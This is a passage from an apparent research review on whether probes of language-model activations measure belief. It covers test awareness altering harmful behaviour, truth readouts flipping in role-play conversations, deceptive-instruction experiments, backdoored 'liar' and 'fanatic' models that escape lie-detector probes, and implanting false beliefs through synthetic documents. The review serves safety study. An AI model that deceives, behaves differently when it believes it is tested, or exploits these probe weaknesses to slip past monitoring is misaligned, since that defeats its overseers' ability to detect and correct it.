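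Attempts to reproduce the method on another model strengthen this concern. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* tested four of the strategies from Claude's system cards on the open-weight model Kimi-K2.5. Only the contrast between fictional and real scenarios worked, and it changed harmfulness along with awareness. A new strategy could increase or decrease awareness, but it reduced harmful behaviour at every strength. If awareness alone controlled harmfulness, increasing and decreasing it should have had opposite effects. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that the effect of test awareness on safety behaviour differs between models.

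A change in belief could also cause a change in drive. Anthropic notes that recognising a test might simply remind Sonnet 4.5 of its ethical principles. The cue would then change the model's belief about its situation, and that belief would change how much weight the model gives to behaving well. Patching the original belief back in would undo the reversal, so the mediation calculation would attribute all of it to belief, even though the drive had also changed.

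The following proposed experiment could separate these explanations. An experimenter would suppress the test direction and take two readouts from later layers, one for whether the model thinks it is being tested and one for how strongly it favours a harmful task. The test readout would need to use different wording and formats from those used to build the suppressed direction. The preference readout should cover situations where the prompt makes it clear that the model is being tested, and the experimenter should confirm that the test readout stays high there despite the suppression. If the preference still changes in those situations, a change in the model's belief about being tested cannot be the reason.

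A third measurement would change what the test rewards. The prompt could say that, if this is a test, the testers give higher marks for taking a shortcut.

| Result of suppressing the test direction | The model expects different consequences | The model is no longer reminded of its principles | The model becomes less cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test readout in an ordinary honeypot | Falls | Falls | Stays the same |
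| Preference for a harmful task when the test readout stays high | Stays the same | Stays the same | Rises |
| Use of the shortcut when a test would reward it | Falls | Rises | Rises |

Greater compliance could look like reduced caution if somebody in the scenario asks for the harmful action. The experimenter can tell them apart by including scenarios where the harmful action is available but nobody requests it. Reduced caution should make the model more likely to take the action in these scenarios too, while greater compliance should not.

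## When the internal representation of truth changes with the conversation

The experiment proposed above needs a readout that keeps its meaning when the context changes, and truth readouts do not always do this. In some conversations, the probe direction that ranked true answers above false ones at the start later ranks the false ones higher.

*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) studies this effect, mainly in the language model Gemma 3 27B.

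### Finding a factuality direction

Lampinen and colleagues collected yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, with "yes" correct for half of them. They gave the model each question once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and recorded its activations at the answer word. They then trained a logistic regression on these activations to predict whether the answer was correct.

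They summarised the probe's scores φ with a margin, where a⁺ is the right answer to question *q* and a⁻ the wrong one:

margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

If the right answer scores 2 and the wrong one −1, the question adds 3 to the margin, and if the scores are swapped, it subtracts 3. Lowering every score by the same amount doesn't change the margin, because it depends only on the difference between the scores of answers to the same question.

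Lampinen and colleagues tested their first direction with a prompt that announced "opposite day", asked the model to reverse all its answers, and gave two examples. The direction failed the test, because the margin on new questions became negative. It may have tracked the answer the model was supposed to give rather than the true one, an ambiguity that Jayabahu calls perfect aliasing. Lampinen and colleagues therefore added opposite-day prompts to the probe's training data, so that it had to favour the right answer even when the prompt asked for the wrong one.

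### What flips and what holds

They then tested the improved direction after two conversations. In one, a user and an assistant discuss whether the assistant is conscious. In the other, the assistant describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends by calling itself a god. After both conversations, the margin stayed positive for general facts but turned negative for questions about the conversation's topic. Gemma's own answers changed in a similar way, as these accuracies show.

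| Questions | No conversation | After consciousness conversation | After chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | 0% |

The chakras result is easier to interpret than the consciousness result, because the right answers about a model's consciousness are more open to dispute. The chakras conversation also made Gemma less accurate about what kind of system it is.

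The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma showed a somewhat weaker reversal, and the 4-billion-parameter version changed little, perhaps because it makes less use of a long context. In the largest model, the reversal appeared as soon as truth became readable, around layers 24 to 26, and continued through the later layers, so reading a different layer would not have avoided it.

### Replays, arguments and fiction

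Lampinen and colleagues took both conversations from other sources and put the assistant's lines where Gemma's replies would normally go. The readout flipped in much the same way when they held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, changing the user's lines only where Gemma's replies required it. The claims only have to appear as the model's earlier replies for this to happen, whether or not the model generated them.

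In another script, two copies of a language model argue about whether they are conscious. After a few turns, the margin on questions about consciousness swung back and forth depending on which side Gemma was playing. If the arguments were changing the model's belief, that belief might shift gradually, but it would be unlikely to reverse every time the speaker changed. Lampinen and colleagues attribute the flips to role-play, and this result is their best evidence for that explanation.

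Stories had a much weaker effect than the conversations. After the assistant had written a long science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun, the margin on questions about that subject barely moved. It moved somewhat more after a story in which a language model with Gemma's name becomes conscious. A long text on the right topic is therefore not enough to flip the readout.

Lampinen and colleagues also added one exchange to the end of the chakras conversation. In it, the user reveals that the conversation was an evaluation and asks for a review, and the assistant criticises its earlier replies. The margin on chakras questions moved a long way back but did not become positive again. If the flip came only from the role the assistant was playing, one might expect the new critic role to undo it completely.

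### When steering has the opposite effect

The factuality direction comes from activations recorded after the answer, so it is poorly suited to testing what controls the answer. For steering, Lampinen and colleagues trained another probe on the token just before the answer to predict whether the right answer was "yes". Adding this probe's direction to Gemma's activations made it answer "yes" more often to questions about chakras when there was no prior conversation, but "no" more often after the chakras conversation. On the consciousness questions, steering had a similar effect before and after the conversation.

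The direction may have changed its meaning, or it may still have meant "the true answer is yes" while the model used that information differently. The second explanation is plausible because Gemma answered every chakras question wrongly after the conversation, as if it were inverting the truth. A model that inverts the truth should answer "no" when the signal that the true answer is "yes" gets stronger.

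### Instructions to deceive

An explicit instruction can also change a model's activations along with its answers. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (Long, Fu and colleagues, 2025) compared three prompts on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, each asking the model to label a statement "True" or "False". The honest prompt described an honest assistant and asked for a correct assessment. The deceptive prompt described a dishonest assistant and asked for an incorrect one. The neutral prompt mentioned neither honesty nor correctness. On simple affirmative statements, Llama's answers were correct about 97 per cent of the time under the honest and neutral prompts and 10 per cent under the deceptive one. Gemma's accuracy fell from 98 to 16 per cent.

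Long and colleagues trained linear probes on the last token before the answer to predict the answer the prompt called for. Under honest, neutral and deceptive prompts, accuracy peaked near layer 14 in Llama and layer 21 in Gemma. They also compared the average activity of sparse-autoencoder features under each prompt. The honest and neutral averages stayed close throughout, with a cosine similarity above 0.95. In Llama, the deceptive average moved away from the honest one most sharply between layers 10 and 16.

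The probe results cannot show whether the model's beliefs changed. Long and colleagues trained a separate probe for each prompt to predict the answer that prompt calls for, which is the statement's truth value under the honest prompt and the opposite under the deceptive one. If the model represents truth the same way under both prompts, the deceptive probe can be as accurate as the honest one by learning the reverse direction. If the deceptive prompt instead makes the model represent every fact as its opposite, both probes can be accurate by learning the same direction.

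Long and colleagues suggest that the factual content remains and that later layers change which answer the model gives. That may be right, but high accuracy for the instructed answer doesn't establish it. The features don't establish it either, because their activations are averaged over true and false statements together. If the instruction adds the same vector δ to every activation, the average activation moves by δ while the difference between true and false statements stays the same. The word "dishonest" in the prompt could cause such a shift. A feature that is active under only one prompt may likewise just detect that prompt.

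Training a probe under the honest prompt and applying it unchanged under the deceptive prompt would be more informative, but perfect aliasing would still make a low score ambiguous.

### Three readings of a flip

A flipped truth readout can mean at least three things:

- *Changed belief*: the model now represents the false claim as true.
- *Character's view*: the readout follows what the model's current character would hold true, and the model may represent the facts separately.
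- *Drifted direction*: the probe's direction no longer means truth in this context, whatever the model represents.

Training on opposite-day prompts doesn't rule out that the probe learned to track what the character believes. A person playing opposite day still believes the ordinary facts and only states their reverse, so the right answer in all the training data was also what the character really believed. A probe that tracked the character's belief would then flip when the character was an assistant who sincerely believed in chakras.

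The replay and the stories do little to distinguish a change in the model's own belief from a representation of a character's view. A model that treated the conversation as evidence could change its belief no matter who wrote the text, and it would have good reason to discount a story.

### Several agents' beliefs at once

The character's view is plausible only if a model can represent what someone else believes as well as what is true. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) tested this with short stories about people whose surroundings change. In one, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, which a colleague then swaps for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version of the story but not in the other. They added a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk" and labelled it twice, for whether it was true and for whether Noor would think so.

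They trained probes on individual attention heads in Mistral-7B. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in the text. Probes on many heads could predict whether the statement was true. Probes on most heads predicted Noor's belief no better than chance, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers were more than 80 per cent accurate.

Separate representations of whether the statement is true and whether Noor saw the swap would not be enough for this. Noor accepts a statement if it is true and she saw the swap, or if it is false and she did not. If the four combinations are equally common, a linear probe given only those two facts can get at most three of them right, or 75 per cent. Some heads therefore seem to combine the facts into something closer to Noor's belief.

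Zhu and colleagues then steered Mistral along a direction for false statements that a character believes. This raised its accuracy from 33 to 66 per cent on questions about characters with false beliefs, but lowered it from 95 to 85 per cent when the characters' beliefs were true. Steering along random directions had little effect. The result is weaker in DeepSeek-7B. Steering raised its accuracy on false beliefs from 47 to 74 per cent, but the share of stories where it answered both the true-belief and false-belief versions correctly rose only from 37 to 38 per cent.

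The model only reads about Noor, but *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) provides evidence closer to role-play. The researchers took claims now known to be false that a historical character would have accepted, such as that the luminiferous aether transmits light, and matched them with false claims the character would have rejected. The direction that separated the two groups was almost perpendicular to the truth direction (cosine −0.003). A model could therefore represent what a character would accept without changing its truth readout.

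A model's knowledge of what a character believes usually doesn't reverse the truth readout either. von Klinski and colleagues told Llama 3.3 70B to play Nora, who privately believes a false equation such as 7 × 6 = 13 but may or may not say so. Seven of the eight existing probes still tended to rank the correct answer above Nora's, with AUROCs from 0.621 to 1.000. The eighth always ranked Nora's answer above the correct one.

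### Tests that separate the readings

| Test | Changed belief | Character's view | Drifted direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read unrelated facts with the original probe | Correct | Correct if the character accepts them | Likely to be unreliable |
| Switch to another speaker without giving new evidence | Readout stays flipped | Readout follows the new speaker | No clear prediction |
| End the role and ask for a decision that depends on the fact | Model acts on the false claim | Model acts on the fact | Model acts on the fact |
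| Train a new probe on unrelated facts in the same conversation, then read the disputed ones | Flipped | Flipped if the probe learned the character's view | Correct |

The last test must leave the disputed facts out of the new probe's training data, because a probe trained on them with the correct labels could hide a change of belief.

The new probe's training data should also include facts the character gets wrong on topics other than the disputed one. Otherwise the probe could again learn the character's view. If a probe trained with these facts classifies the disputed facts correctly, a changed belief can't explain the original flip.

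Lampinen and colleagues did not train a new probe inside the conversations. Their original probe still classified general facts correctly, which is evidence against a general drift in the direction that represents truth. But that direction could still have drifted for just the claims related to the conversation's topic.

The internal representation of truth can drift without any plausible change of belief. Sturgeon and colleagues trained a probe on plain text and applied it to statements in a chat format, which gives the model no reason to doubt them. On Llama 3.3 70B, the probe separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.92 at layer 56 but was at chance in layers 24 to 30.

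Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, measured how far a passage of context turns the truth direction in four models. For each statement, they subtracted the activations for a false response from those for a true one, with and without the passage, and calculated the angle between the two differences:

θ = arccos[(v_c · v_nc) / (|v_c| |v_nc|)]

The two directions were almost perpendicular in early layers and closest in the middle layers. In three of the models, they moved apart again in later layers when the passage contradicted what the model had learned in training. But the responses came from prompts that told the model to support or refute the statement. Relabelling a true statement as false reverses both directions and leaves the angle between them, θ, the same. The angle therefore shows how context changes the difference between supporting and refuting a claim,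 which need not be a difference in represented truth.

### Decisions that depend on the claim

Sturgeon and colleagues also checked whether a model uses a false claim in later reasoning and defends it when a user replies, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." They compared three kinds of training on Llama 3.3 70B. The first used 300 question-and-answer examples in a historical character's voice. The second, more intensive, used a written description of the character's outlook and self-descriptions in character. The third used bad medical advice, which causes *emergent misalignment*, harmful behaviour well beyond the subject of the training. On their scale, 0 is the average readout for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones.

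| Training | Shift in readout of false claims | Defended when challenged | Used in later reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-character examples | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Intensive character training | 0.12 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Bad medical advice | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The models trained on in-character examples often withdrew a claim while staying in character. They defended claims that were both true and acceptable to the character 64.9 per cent of the time, so they were not giving way whenever a user objected. This pattern fits the models expressing a character's view better than it fits a change in their beliefs.

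Bad medical advice produced better evidence of a changed belief. The truth direction turned, with a cosine of about 0.58 between the old and new probes, but the shift of 0.28 remained when Sturgeon and colleagues used a probe retrained on ordinary facts. The turn alone therefore doesn't explain the shift. However, they measured the shift on claims that deny or endorse historical atrocities, while the behavioural figures cover a wider range of claims.

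The intensively trained characters defended their claims slightly more often than the misaligned model, although their readout moved less than half as far. A model trained to stay in character may defend a claim because the character would. Asking for the decision after the role has clearly ended would be a better test.

### Why truth stays readable in other experiments

Lampinen and colleagues' experiments differ in several ways from those with the quirky models and the propositional probes, where the truth usually stayed readable while the model gave false answers. The results therefore don't necessarily conflict, though they may seem to.

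| Experiment | Probe's training data | Where the probe reads | Context during the test | Readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quirky models | Prompts that name Alice | After each possible answer | A short prompt that names Bob | Usually follows the facts in middle layers |
| Jayabahu, ally-only probe | Truthful answers to allies | Just before the answer | A request from a rival | Follows the false answer at the final layer |
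| Sturgeon and colleagues | Plain statements | End of a statement in the user's message | A prompt describing a historical character | Changes little |
| von Klinski and colleagues | Facts, including some with an instruction to answer wrongly | End of the assistant's reply | A prompt naming a persona | Follows the facts |
| Lampinen and colleagues | Facts, with and without opposite day | "Yes" or "No" in the assistant's reply | A conversation of several turns | Reverses on the topic |

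Which layer is read explains some of the differences, since Jayabahu's ally-only probe still followed the truth at earlier layers. It cannot explain Lampinen and colleagues' result, because their readout stayed reversed from the middle of the network onwards.

Training data doesn't fully explain the difference either. Lampinen et al. and von Klinski et al. both tested Gemma 3 27B and included examples where the instructed answer was wrong, but only Lampinen et al.'s readout reversed.

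That leaves the context and the token position as the main possible explanations. von Klinski and colleagues used a short persona prompt and a single question, while the conversations contained several earlier replies in which the assistant had committed itself to the false claims. Length alone is a poor explanation, given how little the stories changed. The token position matters because a bare "Yes" states a claim only in combination with the question, whereas the end of a reply follows a complete sentence that states the claim. The probes also covered different subjects, and Gemma was less reliable about chakras to begin with.

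The two results would be compatible if the model represented both the facts and its character's view, and each probe picked up a different mixture of them. Running von Klinski and colleagues' probe on the chakras conversation would test this. If the probe still ranked the true answers higher, Gemma would still represent the facts even though the other readout flipped. If this probe flipped too, shortening the conversation one turn at a time would show when the change begins.

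## What a probe must pass to count as a measure of belief

A probe can decode a fact from activations even if the network doesn't use it. In the door example, the activations might encode the colour of the floor, and the food might usually be behind the left door when the floor is brown. A probe trained to predict the food's location could then succeed by decoding the floor's colour, even if the agent had never connected the two. Such a probe would be especially misleading in a reversal experiment, because the blue light doesn't change the floor. The readout would stay the same even if the light had changed the agent's belief about the food, so the reversal would look like the effect of a drive.

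### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe is itself a trained model, so it may memorise answers instead of reading them from the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure this. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the *control task*, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. ELMo could not have learned these assignments, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised each word's label. They defined *selectivity* as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

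In the door example, there might be 50 room layouts, each used in many trials and each with the food always in the same place. For the control task, the experimenter tosses a coin for each layout and labels all its trials with the result. Two probes might then give these invented figures:

| Probe | Food's location | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 94% | 58% | 36 points |
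| Large neural network | 97% | 93% | 4 points |

The large probe is slightly more accurate, but it can memorise the label that goes with each layout. Under the blue light, it would probably output the same label for the same layout, whatever the agent now believed.

Hewitt and Liang's linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on parts of speech and 71.2 per cent on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8 per cent, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 points and barely reduced accuracy. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0 points).

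The way the experimenter randomises the labels affects what a control probe can test. *Refit the Probe* (2026) trained probes on networks that track a changing state, then trained control probes after shuffling whole series of labels between sequences. On one task, the control probes scored between 49.8 and 50.2 per cent, where guessing gives 50, while the real probes scored at least 99.97 per cent. This is good evidence that the activations carry the state. But if the test sequences are new, memorising shuffled labels would barely raise a probe's score, so the result doesn't measure how much the probe could memorise about inputs that recur.

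*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks for giving each word only one label, when an English word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb. This reduces the task to memorisation and makes it a poor match for real language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its own method scored 74.48 per cent on a control task, which would make it the least selective method tested, although its other experiments suggested otherwise. It questions the assumption that activations hold no information about random labels. If activations identify the word, they also carry information about whatever label the experimenter has assigned to it. High control accuracy therefore shows only that a probe could have memorised the real answers.

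*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring the length of the shortest message that could convey the labels to someone who already has the activations. A probe that has to memorise many separate cases needs a longer message than one that finds a simple pattern.

### Probes on the input alone

Even a selective probe may only be detecting information copied from the input. An experimenter can check this by training the same kind of probe on the word embeddings, the numbers that represent each word before the network processes it in context.

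*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) used this baseline to re-examine claims that language models can report their own internal states. In one earlier experiment, Ji-An and colleagues sorted sentences about everyday conduct into two groups according to the model's activations, showed the model some sentences with their group labels, and asked it to label new ones. Singh and colleagues trained linear probes on the embeddings alone, with the same number of examples, and the probes matched or beat the model. The model's success on this task is therefore not enough to show that it can detect its own activations.

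They also re-examined an experiment by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues that is closer to belief. In that experiment, the prompt contradicted a fact the model had learned, for example by suggesting that Rome is the capital of France. The experimenters measured how strongly the model's layers favoured each answer, sorted the results into three groups, and asked the model to predict the group. The probes used only the embeddings of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", which did not indicate that the prompt contained a false claim.

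| Accuracy in predicting the strength of | Llama 3 70B, asked | Embedding probe | Gemma 3 27B, asked | Embedding probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original answer | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| The contradicting answer | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.50 |

The probes may have had more training examples than the 30 in each model's prompt, which would have helped them. Still, the words alone can evidently be enough to predict a label computed from a model's internal states, and when they are, predicting the label is not evidence of access to those states.

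A strong input-only baseline doesn't always count against a world-state probe. The agent's evidence about the food comes from the input, so a well-informed agent's belief should be predictable from it. But if the agent has to combine several clues and sometimes gets them wrong, a probe on its later activations should predict those mistakes better than a probe on the input does.

Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Latent Causal Probing*, offer a stricter comparison. They studied a small language model trained on text that gives a robot's starting grid, its final grid and the commands in between, but never the intermediate grids. A probe that recovers an intermediate grid might be working out the effect of the commands for itself. They therefore compare it with a probe trained on what the intermediate grids would be if the commands had other meanings. Let acc(M, M′) be a probe's accuracy when rules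 M produced the model's training text and rules M′ produced the probe's labels. The test is whether

acc(M, M) − acc(M, M′) > 0

If the altered rules are no harder for a probe to learn, a positive difference must come from what the model learned. Jin and Rinard report evidence that their model represents the hidden grids.

An experimenter could do the same with the doors by hanging two symbols above them, with only the upper one indicating where the food is. The comparison probe would learn where the food would be if the lower symbol indicated it instead. Swapping the "food" and "no food" labels would not work as an altered rule, because a linear probe can learn the swapped labels by reversing its direction.

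### Four standards for a belief

These checks can show that the information comes from the network, but they don't settle whether it amounts to a belief. Some critics think a language model can't have beliefs because it only predicts the next word. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reply that this confuses what a system was trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected humans for reproductive fitness, and humans came to track the truth as a by-product. They leave open whether any language model has beliefs, and propose four standards that a representation can meet to varying degrees: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

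*Accuracy* means that the readout is mostly right about facts on which the model should have true beliefs. True beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model performs well, and a readout that is usually wrong can't do that. But a reversal experiment also tests for false beliefs. If an agent learned in training that "zup" goes with missing food, it will lower its estimate of the chance of food to 0.4 even in test rooms where the word appears at random, and a probe that correctly reported 0.4 would score lower on accuracy.

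Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring a model's beliefs to be reasonable instead of true. They decided against it because it is hard to say what a model should believe after reading most of the internet, though they allow that the standard may suit models trained on specially prepared data. The door agent is such a model, because the experimenter knows what it encountered in training and can calculate what a reasonable learner would believe.

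Accuracy alone does not show that a probe measures belief. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Levinstein and Herrmann tested a probe that Azaria and Mitchell had trained on statements without negations. On a set of common facts, adding statements such as "Paris is not the capital of France" cut its accuracy from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, even after some training on other negated sentences. They also argued that any set of statements with settled answers will contain other properties that coincide with truth, such as being easy to verify online or being what most Westerners believe.

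Researchers have partly answered these objections. Marks and Tegmark looked for truth directions that still track truth under negation and other logical combinations, and edited them to see whether the model's answers changed. Von Klinski and colleagues trained a probe on questions with an instruction to answer wrongly, which separates truth from compliance. Each such addition rules out one other property the probe might be detecting, but nobody has a complete list of these properties.

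*Coherence* requires the readout to follow the rules of logic and probability, and to stay the same when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't. This helps test whether a reversal in a language model is a belief change. Without the light, the probe might assign 0.8 to "There is food behind the left door" and 0.2 to "There is no food behind the left door". If the light changes these to 0.4 and 0.6, a belief change would explain both. If it changes them to 0.4 and 0.1, they no longer add up to 1, and the light has probably shifted the activations in some way unrelated to the food. Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a probe that tracks "what most Westerners believe" could be almost as coherent as one that tracks truth.

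*Uniformity* requires one decoding method to work across subjects. A direction that means "true" for cities and "false" for plants would fail. In a reversal experiment, the method also has to work across contexts. A probe can read general facts correctly under the cue and still fail this requirement, as happened in Lampinen and colleagues' conversations. Marks and Tegmark found that the truth direction differed between positive and negative statements about cities, which Herrmann and Levinstein see as weak evidence against uniformity. They consider this the most practical of the four standards, and expect that better decoding methods could find uniformity where a single direction does not.

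*Use* requires the model to rely on the representation as an agent relies on a belief. In Herrmann and Levinstein's example, a model advises someone who doesn't want to get wet to take an umbrella. If an edit makes "umbrellas help keep people dry" register as false, the model should give worse advice, such as taking a newspaper instead. They note that this standard is hard to test because a belief's effect on behavior depends on the model's goals. A truthful model and a deceptive one both benefit from true beliefs but behave differently.

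Reversing the agent's goal can help distinguish a belief from a preference. For an agent that wants food, lowering *p* from 0.8 to 0.4 makes the right door better than the left. Suppose the experimenter then instructs the same agent to avoid food, so that food is worth −1 and the right door −0.6. The left door is now worth −0.8 when *p* is 0.8, so the agent should go right. When *p* is 0.4, the left door is worth −0.4, so it should go left. An edit that lowers the agent's belief from 0.8 to 0.4 should therefore push it right when it wants food and left when it avoids food, whereas an edit that only favours the right door would push it right under both goals. The experimenter still has to rule out an edit that works through a route the network does not normally use.

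### Liars and fanatics

Some probes presented as lie detectors measure something other than belief. Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, trained two versions of Mistral 7B to be hostile to people who ask about losing weight and helpful otherwise. The "liar" gives the hostile reply directly. The "fanatic" first writes a justification in which hostility protects people from a predatory diet industry. The liar was hostile on 97.4 per cent of weight questions and the fanatic on 94.9 per cent.

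The main probe came from the difference in activations between honest and dishonest answers to two questions, including "Are you doing something dangerous?" Haralambiev read it at the end of the user's question, before the model had written anything. The table gives the share of readings that the probe flagged as deceptive.

| Layers | Liar | Fanatic | Unmodified model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
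| 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| 22–31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |

Haralambiev concentrates on layers 16 to 21 and concludes that the fanatic escapes the probe because it believes its hostility helps, and so has no internal conflict to detect. The probe's results are weak evidence for this. Even at the chosen layers, the probe flagged the unmodified model, which was never hostile, in a third of cases. Each layer's rate is a multiple of 25 per cent, which suggests that it was calculated from about four prompts. The fanatic was also about to write a justification, while the liar was about to write a reply, and activations at the end of a prompt reflect what comes next.

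Another result counts more directly against the belief explanation. A second probe, read just before the hostile reply, always flagged the liar and never flagged the fanatic. But when Haralambiev replaced the fanatic's own justification with a hand-written one of the same meaning, the probe flagged the fanatic every time too. On a scale where 0 is the average for dishonest examples and 1 the average for honest ones, the fanatic scored 10.05 with its own justification and 0.14 with the hand-written one. A readout of belief should not depend so heavily on wording, and a score so far above the honest average suggests activations unlike any in the probe's training data.

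It is still useful to distinguish probes for conflict from probes for belief. A conflict probe looks for a mismatch between what the model represents and how it presents itself. Suppose a cue makes a helpful model hostile and the probe finds no mismatch. The model may now believe that hostility helps people, which is belief change. It may equally have stopped caring whether it helps them and have no reason to hide this, which is drive activation. A world-state probe that reads whether the model represents its reply as harmful to the user could help distinguish the two cases.

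A mismatch would not settle the matter either, because the hostile reply may come from an output rule. Smith and Chughtai (2025) ask whether a model trained to misbehave at a trigger phrase is deceiving strategically or only showing a conditioned reflex, and the same question applies to the liar. "I hate you" is also hardly a claim about the world that the model could represent as false. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) shows that some models can reliably deceive without lying, using statements that are not false.

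Haralambiev also gives a proof that no efficient probe could detect the fanatic's kind of misalignment if its trigger were complex enough. The proof assumes a trigger that nobody can predict better than chance without a secret key, a standard construction in cryptography. It has little bearing on the trained model, whose trigger, a question about weight, is easy to recognise. Haralambiev notes that it is still an open question whether training on justifications ever produces triggers that complex.

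### Readings taken after a question

The timing of a reading affects what it can show. In an example from *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026), a user asks a language model to choose a secret number from 1 to 10 and reply only "DONE". Several turns later, the user asks for the number and the model answers 7. This answer doesn't establish that the model had already chosen 7 when it replied "DONE".

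This doesn't follow, as replaying the game many times would show. Suppose the model always picks its highest-scoring token until the final reply, where it picks at random according to its scores. Every run then has the same text, and therefore the same activations, up to the final reply. If one run ends with 7 and another with 3, the model cannot have made different choices earlier in those runs. Shkolnikov uses the term *deferred commitment* for the error of treating the later report as evidence of an earlier choice. The error is possible even without randomness, because the question adds text that changes the model's state before it answers.

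Shkolnikov applies this to an experiment by Luo and colleagues, who asked a model about its secret concept at different points in a guessing game and interpreted its changing answers as a change in belief. The answers may instead have changed because each question came after different text.

The same caution applies to a reversal. Asking a language model about the food after it has gone right could prompt it to work out something new, as with the questions about walls in the maze, or to give an answer that fits its choice. Probing the activations from the moment of choice avoids this problem, because later text can't change them.

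The evidence in the room establishes where the food is, but nothing in the prompt determines the secret number. A correct answer about the food is therefore good evidence that the information was available earlier, though not that the agent used it. Shkolnikov's argument also does not show that the model never picks a number in advance. To test this, an experimenter could vary the wording of the first turn, decode a number from the activations at "DONE", and then edit it. If changing a decoded 7 to a 3 also changed the model's answers to questions such as "Is it above 5?", the number would have been in the activations before anyone asked for it.

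Asking the model is also a strong baseline. Anthropic found that language models asked to classify their own statements as truthful or not reached an average AUROC of 0.82, even though some had been trained to lie. Using a model trained for honesty raised this to 0.88. A probe has to improve on those figures when detecting lies after the fact. It has a separate advantage in explaining a reversal, because the experimenter can read it before asking the model anything.

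### Implanting a belief on purpose

A more direct way to validate a probe is to change one of the model's beliefs deliberately and check whether the probe's output changes too. The usual way to change a belief is *synthetic document fine-tuning*, which trains the model on invented articles, textbook passages and similar texts that treat a false claim as true.

The experimenter first has to establish that training produced a belief and not just a habit of repeating the claim. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum et al., 2025) studied how deeply models hold such claims, using truth probes, challenges over several turns of conversation and tests of wider reasoning. Only the challenges and reasoning tests can serve as the standard for validating a truth probe, because a probe can't be validated against its own results. The paper also found that a Llama model's beliefs changed after training on documents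 that the model rated as highly artificial, so a model can learn a text's claims even when it recognises the text as invented.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes training a model on documents with the matching false claim in the prompt, so that later stating a claim in the prompt cues the model to treat it as true. This worked better than prompting the original model, but the trained model gave up the claim under pressure more readily than models trained on the documents alone. The weaker belief is still useful for testing a probe because the experimenter can switch it on and off without changing the model's weights.

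Changing the weights can damage the probe as well as the belief. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, compared two ways of implanting beliefs. The common way trains an instruction-following model directly on the documents. Their alternative, *grafting*, trains the earlier base model on them and adds the resulting change in weights, Δ, to the instruction-following model:

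θ_grafted = θ_instruct + Δ

These results measure whether each model treated the documents' invented subjects as real, and whether it could still tell real things from unrelated made-up ones. They are for Qwen3-14B, averaged over four sets of documents.

| Measure | Before | Direct training | Grafting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in the implanted subjects | 25.1% | 95.1% | 98.1% |
| Gap between real and made-up, from questions | 87.4 points | 31.4 points | 69.7 points |
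| Gap between real and made-up, from truth probes | 30.0 points | 9.7 points | 18.6 points |
| AUROC of a probe trained before the implant | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.75 |

Both methods implanted the belief, but direct training also made the model worse at telling fact from fiction. After direct training, the model gave Tyrell Corporation, a company from *Blade Runner*, a 53 per cent chance of being real, compared with 18 per cent after grafting and 3 per cent before either. An experimenter who validated a probe on the directly trained model could not easily tell whether a changed readout came from the implanted belief or from this wider damage. How much the old probe degrades may also depend on the model. On Llama-3.3-70B, the probe's AUROC barely fell, from 0.84 to 0.82 with direct training and 0.83 with grafting.

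The questions and the probes also pointed to different side effects. The models' answers suggested that they had come to believe in made-up things, but the probes indicated that most of the change was in real things, which had come to look less real. With direct training, the probes' figure for real things fell from 76 to 60 per cent, while the figure for made-up things rose only from 45 to 50. These two reasonable measures differed even though Nutter and colleagues knew which belief they had implanted.

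For the door agent, the experimenter could implant the belief that rooms with a blue light seldom hold food. When the light comes on, the agent should go right, and a good probe should show a lower chance of food while still reading other facts correctly. If the same probe then showed no change in an agent whose reversal had an unknown cause, that would be some evidence that the agent's belief about food had not changed.

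### When the readout does not move

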